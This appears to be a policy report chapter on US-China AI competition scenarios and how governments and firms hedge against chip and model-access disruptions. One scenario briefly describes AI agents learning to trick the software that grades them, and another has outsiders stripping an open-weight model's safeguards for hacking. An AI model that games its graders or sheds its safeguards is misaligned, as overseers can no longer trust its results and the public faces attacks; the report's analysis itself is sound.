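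A Chinese move that cuts off Taiwan's chips, a global recession and the 2024 US election were among the original 25 developments. The team left them out of the nine because they affect AI mainly by changing other items on the list. This kept the number of combinations manageable, but it meant the team never combined a Taiwan crisis with each of the other futures. In the Hot War ending, an invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of training compute. An invasion might have less effect in Plateau, where companies have already cut back on large training runs, but neither Plateau ending includes one.

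### A future in which funding dries up

At the start of Plateau, companies are running short of good training data, and AI agents are learning to trick the software that grades them. The trade war between the United States and China flares up again and makes American data centres more expensive. Analysts expect a recession, and investors become reluctant to fund larger projects.

Companies still release the biggest models of mid-2026, because they had financed the data centres for them before the downturn. Later in the year, they can no longer pay for ever-larger training runs and turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops. Officials in both countries stop talking about an AI arms race, because they no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military advantage.

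In one scenario, set in 2027, an invented company called FrontierAI bets on a training run that uses five times as much compute as any public model. In one ending, the result disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap and useful AI keeps spreading and most people have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable open-weight model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and hackers use it for a wave of attacks.

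The delay in the story shows how a forecaster who saw large models still coming out in mid-2026 might wrongly conclude that the downturn had done no harm.

The scenario is less helpful for judging how much damage geopolitical tension does by itself. Investors in the story also leave because AI has hit technical limits and businesses are slow to adopt it. The trade war is the same in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether one training run works. In the real world, where AI had not hit those technical limits, American AI attracted huge private investment in 2025 despite Trump's worldwide tariffs and China's rare-earth controls.

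### Eight worlds for American policy

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, designed a simpler set of scenarios for policymakers. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks three either-or questions:

- Will AI progress continue to superintelligence, or will AI stay "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and limited for a long time?
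- Is it easy or hard to catch up with someone else's breakthrough?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or holding back and planning to copy it?

The answers combine into eight worlds, each with its own priorities for the United States.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and avoid losing control |
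| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Holding back | Use a large lead responsibly |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare defences for AI that spreads everywhere |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Holding back | Make use of a brief lead |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research for a long contest and spread American AI |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Holding back | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
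| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Get American systems into wide use abroad first |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Holding back | Make American systems the world's default |

China is racing in both World One and World Seven, but the recommended policies are nearly opposite. In World One, whoever reaches superintelligence first could gain a lasting advantage. The United States would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them, protect models and data centres from theft, and consider a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project. It would also talk to China about the danger of losing control of AI and perhaps try to agree on limits.

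In World Seven, secrecy achieves little because rivals soon copy every advance. The United States would do better to release or widely license safe versions of its models and pay for data centres in other countries, so that those countries don't build on Chinese systems. Export controls would be less useful and might do harm.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 looks like good policy in World One, because it protects a lead that could last. In World Seven, Chinese laboratories would catch up despite the rule, and a Brazilian bank waiting for an American licence might buy Chinese equipment instead.

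Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how the policy would do in the most dangerous worlds. They recommend that officials prefer policies that work in several worlds or that can be reversed.

Suppose officials score three policies out of 10. Strict chip controls score 10 in World One and 2 in World Seven, open sales score 0 and 8, and a mixed policy scores 7 and 6. The mixed policy comes second in both worlds, but it is never more than three points behind the best policy, while strict controls fall up to six points behind and open sales up to ten.

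The mixed policy is therefore the safest choice for someone with no idea which world is coming. But if these are the only two possibilities, strict controls have a higher average score than the mixed policy once World One is more than 57% likely, and open sales do once it is less than 22% likely. Scenarios can show that the mixed policy works acceptably in both worlds, but justifying a different choice requires an estimate of how likely each world is, which scenarios can't provide.

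Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the three questions also affect one another. Export controls can make catching up harder, and China's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. They expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. World Two could therefore turn into World One before officials finished carrying out their plan for it.

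It can also be hard to tell which scenario is unfolding. When Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved, it gave up computing power that its laboratories wanted. This could mean that China isn't racing, or that it is preparing for a longer race with its own chips.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes one future that the company wants and one that it fears. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones.

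In the second future, the gaps remain or the controls loosen, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI abroad. It can spare its own older chips for foreign data centres because it meets part of the demand at home with American chips it has bought, smuggled or rented.

Anthropic supports tighter controls, including more money for enforcement and limits on foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to stop Chinese companies from using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. The paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On these figures, controls are not helping China's chip industry catch up.

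Anthropic would benefit from these policies, since it competes with cheaper Chinese models. Rhodium Group had already pointed out in early 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had a business interest in the restrictions they were lobbying for. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the choice of scenarios favours the argument. The outcome is good if the government does what Anthropic recommends and bad if it doesn't. No scenario shows strict controls failing, or the United States keeping a large lead without them, so the scenarios can't test whether the recommended policies would work.

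Events soon went beyond both scenarios. Four weeks after the paper came out, the US government forced Anthropic's best models offline. In November the government restricted the rental of chips abroad, as Anthropic had wanted. Beijing turned away most of the chips it was allowed to buy, whereas in Anthropic's second scenario China takes all the American chips it can get.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He notes that Anthropic expected transformative AI by 2028, although Amodei had earlier said 2026 or 2027. Ding says people have been telling him since 2017 that such AI is two years away. If it is ten years away instead, the controls have more time to backfire.

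Ding also doubts Anthropic's claim that armed forces can put new AI abilities to use in weeks. Electricity took decades to change armies, and its main effects were on communication, transport and logistics. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software entirely with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes. A large organisation would have to make many more adjustments.

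His objection is weaker for cyberattacks, because a hacker who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it without reorganising an army. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier version of its hacking-capable model, helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. One reader also complained that Ding hardly considers that AI might speed up its own development.

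Ding questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer, citing a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. He adds that tighter chip controls could make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. He says other futures are more likely than the two Anthropic describes, but he doesn't write scenarios for them.

### How an earlier set has aged

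*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a RAND paper, describes four futures that differ in who controls AI development: American companies, the US government, China, or an international partnership of governments and companies. In the "Chinese Surprise" scenario, Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute announce a breakthrough that Western officials hadn't expected. The experts RAND consulted agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance.

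The real surprise came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The experts could defend their forecast, because R1 followed an approach that OpenAI had introduced, and they had expected China to be good at improving other countries' technology. But an official who had planned for Chinese Surprise could have used much of that plan, even though DeepSeek does not appear in the story and the experts had thought the event unlikely.

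Pavel and colleagues were less successful with a claim that applied to all four scenarios. They wrote that AI lacks obvious inputs for governments to control and that computing power is widely available. BIS had widened its chip controls less than three weeks earlier, and those controls have remained Washington's main way of limiting Chinese AI. This mistake is more serious than a wrong detail in one scenario, because adding scenarios built on the same claim wouldn't reveal it.

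A later RAND report presents eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI) (RAND, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, 2025). Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In Cold War 2, many developers build AGI and America's rivals gain power. In The New '90s, development is centralised and the United States moves ahead. In The Corked Bottle, the world stops developing AGI after a large AI malfunction.

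The Centre for Future Generations also divided its scenarios into centralised and decentralised ones. This agreement is weak evidence that the distinction is right, because the same people advise several of these projects. The centre's 20 experts included one from RAND, as well as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project.

### Testing assumptions one at a time

Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis starts with a policy and asks what would have to be true for it to work. It finds five assumptions behind American AI policy:

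1. Chip controls will hold back China's chipmaking and widen the American lead in hardware.
2. Chinese AI companies will mostly be unable to compete outside China.
3. American companies can protect their investments in frontier models from foreign imitators.
4. American strength in chips, software and cloud services will make other countries dependent on the United States.
5. AI will need exponentially more electricity.

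For each assumption, Rhodium Group gives reasons to believe it, things that could undermine it and signs to watch for. China's lack of extreme ultraviolet machines supports the first assumption, but foreign engineers still service older machines in Chinese factories, which could undermine it. BIS made American equipment makers withdraw their engineers from advanced production lines, while their foreign competitors had to remove only staff with American passports. Japan and the Netherlands refused to go further. Their companies argued that if they withdrew their engineers, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would quickly fill the gap, and foreign suppliers would no longer see how the factories were progressing.

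One sign to watch is the chips specialists find when they take apart Huawei's phones. In 2023 they found one that showed SMIC was making better progress than American officials had thought. A later model had only slightly better chips, which suggested that progress had slowed. Such signs make it easier to notice when an assumption is failing. Foretell similarly used short-term questions to track a broad scenario.

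Rhodium predicted the direction of American policy fairly accurately. It expected Washington to restrict the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China, as happened briefly to the H20, and to impose controls on cloud providers. But both measures addressed known gaps in the rules, which made them easier to predict.

Checking assumptions separately can hide the links between them. If China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, the first assumption would fail. Chinese companies could then build AI data centres abroad, which would weaken the second and fourth.

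### Who plays, and what they can do

Policy games put people under time pressure and make them deal with one another. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They can race to build more powerful AI or try to cooperate.

Its facilitators looked back on 43 games played over four years and found several recurring patterns. Races made the simulated world less stable, and players needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe. Companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, and AI abilities could change very quickly.

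Some of these patterns may come from the game's design. The game is meant to simulate a race, so players racing is unsurprising, and if the rules allow sudden jumps in ability, some games will have them. Playing 43 times shows how different people respond to the same rules, but not whether the rules resemble the world. The clashes between companies and governments are probably better evidence because they depend more on how people negotiate, though the designers still decided what each side wanted.

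RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and have a narrower task. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who prepare security decisions for the president. They face a sudden crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. The player acting as national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group works out what the crisis means and recommends a response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

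Girven reports that by October 2025 RAND had run 52 two-hour game sessions, based on nine crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. The players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The results for any one crisis can still depend on very few groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is based on four runs. If only half of all possible groups would choose a certain response, all four groups would still choose it about 6% of the time. People who agree to take part in an AI crisis exercise may also take the danger more seriously than the officials who would face a real crisis.

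In the RAND exercises, all the players are on the American side, so the organisers have to supply Beijing's reaction. In Intelligence Rising, other players can respond in ways the organisers hadn't planned. The RAND format is better suited to finding out what American officials would need in a crisis. After an exercise on biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, suggested better biological early-warning systems, closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI, and playbooks for using these tools.

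Governments also hold less formal exercises. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, spent a day working through AI security scenarios with people from government, universities and business. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, helped organise the event and describes it in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

Policy games could improve decisions like the Fable 5 order of June 2026. A player representing Anthropic could have pointed out within minutes that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so barring foreigners would cut off everyone. The organisers would have needed to invite someone who knew how Anthropic's accounts worked, but not to predict the jailbreak.

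## How governments and companies hedge against reversals

A hedge requires spending now to limit the loss if events turn out badly. Buying one is routine when an insurer can calculate the odds. Nobody can calculate them for a blockade of Taiwan or a new directive from the commerce secretary, so planners need another way to decide how much to spend.

### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Analysts using robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail. Planners usually start by agreeing on a forecast and then choose the best response to it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, then searching the results for what the failures have in common.

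Governments and companies can compare plans by regret, the difference between how well a plan does in a given future and how well the best available plan would have done there. A robust plan keeps regret tolerable across many futures, even if it isn't the best on average.

A hypothetical country without its own frontier developer can rely entirely on American models or pay for a domestic fallback. The table shows each policy's net benefit in points, and the average treats the three futures as equally likely.

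| Policy | Access continues | Ban of a few weeks | Ban of a year | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on American models | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 35 |
| Pay for a fallback | 75 | 70 | 55 | 67 | 25 |

Relying on American models is better on average than using the fallback, but it does 35 points worse in a long ban. The fallback is never more than 25 points behind, so a government that could tolerate a shortfall of 25 points but not 35 would pay for the fallback.

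With the same numbers, and assuming continued access and a short ban are equally likely, the fallback is better on average only if the probability of a long ban is above 39%. Few people would put it that high, so the case for the fallback here depends on how much the government wants to avoid the worst outcome.

A weakness of ranking policies by worst regret is that an official could change the recommendation just by adding a bad option. Suppose officials also consider an exclusive deal with one American company, worth 115 points if access continues, 60 in a short ban and nothing in a long one. The deal is the worst of the three policies on both measures. But it raises the fallback's worst regret to 40, so relying on American models now has the lowest worst regret and replaces the fallback as the recommendation.

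RAND often tests a plan by counting the possible futures in which it would miss its goals. In 2007 it tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan in 200 possible futures. The plan cost at least 20% more than expected in about 120 of them, mostly when lower rainfall than expected coincided with less water seeping underground and larger effects of climate change on imported water. RAND then added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand passed a set limit. That reduced the failures to about 30 without extra spending at the start.

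The imaginary country could similarly store a copy of an open-weight model and arrange to buy servers if a ban lasted more than a month, but this works only if servers are still for sale by then. A ban can also come with much less warning than a drought, which a water agency has years to notice. In June 2026, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models.

The method can also handle uncertainty about what politicians will do. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that future Congresses would give uninsured owners nothing after a large attack, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100% and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any level above zero. This is RAND's account of its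 own success, but it shows how one assumption about politicians can decide a result, as it could for a company that assumes today's chip rules will last.

Running a model thousands of times can't correct a mistake that is in every run, such as the assumption in all of RAND's 2023 scenarios that governments would find computing power hard to control.

### Chip factories outside Taiwan

TSMC received a record $5.1 billion in subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in the first nine months of 2026, according to UA.News' *TSMC receives a record $5.1 billion in subsidies*. The Chinese subsidies support a factory in Nanjing, which the other three governments could rely on very little in a war with China. The United States also raised its tax credit for TSMC's qualifying investments in Arizona from 25% to 35%.

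TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$54.0 billion (about $1.6 billion) in those nine months, up from NT$4.8 billion a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍*. It lost money as recently as 2024. TSMC's chief financial officer says the first Arizona factory produces at least as high a share of working chips as its flagship factory in Taiwan, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting.

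These results show that TSMC can run an advanced factory in the United States, but not that it could do so as profitably without subsidies. TSMC (2026) told investors in July that its overseas factories were reducing its overall profit margin, which can happen even when a factory in Arizona makes money, if it earns less than one in Taiwan.

TSMC's hedge in Arizona is also small so far. Its operations there earned about 2% of the company's net profit in the third quarter. More than 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *tsmc overseas fabs a success*. TSMC has increased its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, but its second factory there will not begin volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Equipment will not start arriving at the third factory until September 2027, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves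 past initial hurdles*.

Shortages of construction workers and infrastructure limit TSMC's pace in Arizona more than money does. The company has also had trouble getting visas for foreign staff and is worried about water, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC is developing 13 sites in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The company still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan first.

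TSMC plans to eventually make 30% of its most advanced chips, those at 2 nanometres and below, in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. In the simple delay model, where installed compute normally doubles every year, the delay after two years would be 13 months instead of 19 if 30% of supply survived a war rather than 10%.

That gain depends on finishing the chips outside Taiwan too. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had sent the first chips made in Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The company plans packaging plants in Arizona but was still preparing the site in July 2026. New locations also have their own weak points. TrendForce reported that a shortage of industrial gas briefly disrupted the Arizona factory in 2025.

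The subsidies could still be worth the money. Bloomberg put the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion. If the chance of war is 10%, $5.1 billion in subsidies would pay for itself by reducing the damage by 0.5%. But TSMC might have built some of the factories anyway, since its largest American customers want more capacity and the Trump administration has pressed it to expand in the United States. In that case, part of the money buys no extra protection.

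### Stockpiles and Chinese chips

Stockpiles are quicker to arrange than factories, but they work better for gallium, which keeps its value in storage, than for chips, which newer models outperform. If Nvidia's chips continue to improve at their recent rate, a chip stored for two years will be only about 38% as fast as the newest. Huawei's chip stockpile in 2020 therefore gave it time to find other suppliers but could not have kept it competitive for long.

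Helium is harder to store, because a large reserve needs a space such as an underground cavern. The US government sold its reserve in 2024, which saved the cost of keeping it but left the government with less protection when the war with Iran cut off Qatar's supply.

China hedges mainly by buying domestic chips, which were due to make up about half of its AI chip market in 2026. In the meantime, it gives up computing power. The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $14 billion at the rough price of $24,000 a chip implied by Nvidia's sales.

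Chinese chipmakers have more customers, but according to figures Anthropic cites, Huawei's output is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. Buying from Huawei protects a Chinese laboratory from a ban on Nvidia's chips, but much less from a ban on servicing the foreign machines that make Huawei's chips.

### National computing programmes

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Other governments are spending heavily to get more of their own, as figures collected by Woodward and Rogoyski show.

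| Place | Programme | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024, with a 5-gigawatt campus planned | American chips and export conditions, including limits on cooperation with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology rules |
| European Union | €200 billion target, including four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, and electricity at about twice the American price |
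| Britain | £2 billion to increase public computing twentyfold by 2030 | American frontier models |

Britain increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold within a year of its January 2025 plan. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much.

About 70% of the national AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a data centre to avoid American cloud companies may therefore still need American chips. If relations with the United States worsen, it can keep using the chips it already has, so the data centre gives it some protection without making it independent.

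### A layered strategy for countries without frontier developers

Woodward and Rogoyski think nearly all countries other than the United States and China should give up on training models that match the best from those two. Single training runs are likely to cost over a billion dollars by 2027, and a country that managed one would soon have to pay for a bigger one. They recommend combining several cheaper forms of protection, each of which has weaknesses.

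Governments would negotiate access guarantees that include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation if access ended. Countries with something to offer in return, such as the Netherlands with ASML, have the best chance of getting these terms. But a later president could break the promise, and an exception for allies fails if the company can't tell which users qualify, as happened in June 2026. Guarantees can also require concessions, such as the limits on working with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted.

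A government could run models for its most sensitive work on computers it controls, so that nobody abroad could switch the service off. This would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the computers would still contain imported chips, and the government of the country that supplies them could refuse to license replacements. The largest open models also need a lot of equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

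Governments and companies can keep a copy of an open-weight model as a fallback. The copy will keep working whatever its developer or any government later decides, but it may not be good enough. In the joint British and American test, the open-weight Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models took full control in about 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

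New open models may also become harder to get. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on more AI technologies, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models on security grounds. An association of smaller technology companies argued separately that the government should treat models run on American computers differently from services controlled in China. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

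An American restriction might reach allied countries through American cloud companies, or through pressure on those countries' governments. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the model files themselves and keep enough computers ready to run them. A country that did so could still run the models it had stored, but would miss later improvements.

**Pooled regional capacity.** Several small countries can share a computer that none could afford alone. Their combined spending may still be modest next to that of one American company. The large sites planned by the EU would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. Members would also have to agree on who gets priority in a crisis, and an election in one country could delay the project for the rest.

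Trained people can test models, adapt them and keep the fallback working. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs tens of millions of dollars a year, including independent testing. These people may leave for countries with better-paid jobs and larger computers. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in 2025. This should make it easier for other countries to keep theirs, though a new American visa policy could reverse the decline.

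With these measures, a sudden ban would leave most countries with worse service instead of none. They would do less for a hospital or bank defending itself against attackers who have better models. Woodward and Rogoyski think basic security, such as installing software updates promptly, would almost certainly protect a country with little money better today than training its own model would.

Some governments also hedge by avoiding a choice between the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes how South Korea, Singapore and India use delay and selective cooperation to keep access to both countries' technology. This applies the value of waiting to diplomacy, and it has few drawbacks while neither power insists on a choice, but Washington can make it harder to sustain. Since November 2026, Singaporean data-centre companies have needed licences for advanced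 American chips, and serving Chinese customers can make those licences harder to get.

### How companies protect themselves

Nvidia took its $5.5 billion charge on the H20 because it had designed the chip for China and couldn't easily sell its inventory elsewhere. It has since told investors not to count on further H200 sales in China. This protects investors from disappointment but doesn't recover the cost of chips already made. Making products that other customers will buy is better protection. Nvidia can do this while demand exceeds supply, but not in a slump.

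TSMC is trying to reduce its exposure to Chinese controls. In October 2026 it began exploring equipment with fewer rare-earth parts, although Observer describes the company's talks with suppliers as preliminary. It has also sent teams to look at sites in Texas. Customers may pay for part of these measures, since analysts quoted by TrendForce in 2025 expected price increases of more than 10% at TSMC's American factories.

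Companies that use AI can spread their risk at lower cost. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest two independent model suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, plus an open-weight model running at home. Companies should also practise switching between them, because software built around one model may not work well with another. But a bank may be unwilling to send confidential data to a Chinese supplier, and two American suppliers could both be subject to the same order.

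In a survey of start-up founders backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their customer-facing work on open models. The survey comes from a letter campaigning for open models, and the companies may have chosen them mainly because they were cheaper. Most ran the models on American cloud services or their own computers, and those using the cloud could still lose access if the provider had to remove a model.

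Spreading data centres across countries is a good hedge only if the same event is unlikely to stop them all, and it can replace one risk with another. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move their work abroad after the drone strikes of March 2026. But a company that expanded in Malaysia to avoid power shortages at home might now have to wait for American chip licences.

### Rules that people can plan around

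Governments can reduce the need for these hedges by making their own decisions easier to predict, for example by setting review dates. Congress created the terrorism-insurance guarantee in 2002 and was debating its renewal in 2007, whereas China's latest extension suspended its mineral ban for only two months. An American buyer could build a gallium recycling plant during a five-year suspension but would barely have time to fill a warehouse in two months. Review dates are more useful when a government also says what would change its decision, as the water agency did.

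Transition periods give companies time to adapt. The November 2026 rule gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, but new chip shipments needed one within three days because a longer delay would have let buyers rush in extra orders. Advance notice is less of a problem for online models, because customers can't stockpile access in the same way. But if a model could help attackers immediately, even a short delay might be dangerous.

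Governments can also protect existing contracts, which makes companies more willing to invest. In the earlier example of a data centre that cost 100, the company would build immediately if the centre would be worth more than about 93 without its licence, and a promise to honour signed contracts could raise its value above that level. In June 2026 the commerce secretary did something similar for employment when he let Anthropic's foreign staff resume work on Mythos 5. China's new registration rule, by contrast, covers technology deals already in progress. However, protecting contracts may lead companies to rush to sign them before a deadline.

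With a numerical threshold, companies know when a rule will apply. A supplier can calculate whether the computing power a data centre rents to Chinese firms exceeds the November 2026 limit, although the supplier may struggle to identify all the customers. Anthropic's draft safety bill similarly sets minimum levels of damage and casualties that a model must threaten before the government can seek to block it. But when a limit is clear, companies also know how to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

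Vague rules are harder to evade and can have effects far beyond their text. After BIS listed one of their Chinese customers, American suppliers also dropped many customers that were not on any list. This increased the pressure on China, but the suppliers lost business. Beijing gets a similar advantage from suspending its mineral ban instead of repealing it, which gives Washington a reason to keep its side of the truce.

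This leverage weakens as buyers find alternatives. TSMC is looking for equipment with fewer rare earths even though most of China's October 2025 controls never took effect. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The leverage a government gets from uncertainty therefore lasts longest for goods that take many years to replace, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and fades quickly for goods like neon, for which buyers soon found other sources.

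Governments could try to stay unpredictable to rivals while giving allies clear rules. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend publishing criteria and letting allied cybersecurity agencies keep access when a model is otherwise restricted. Guaranteeing access is easier for a few known agencies than for ordinary trade. BIS added Singapore and Malaysia to its licensing rules because it thought chips sold there were helping Chinese companies, and a guarantee of unrestricted sales to those countries would have protected that trade too.
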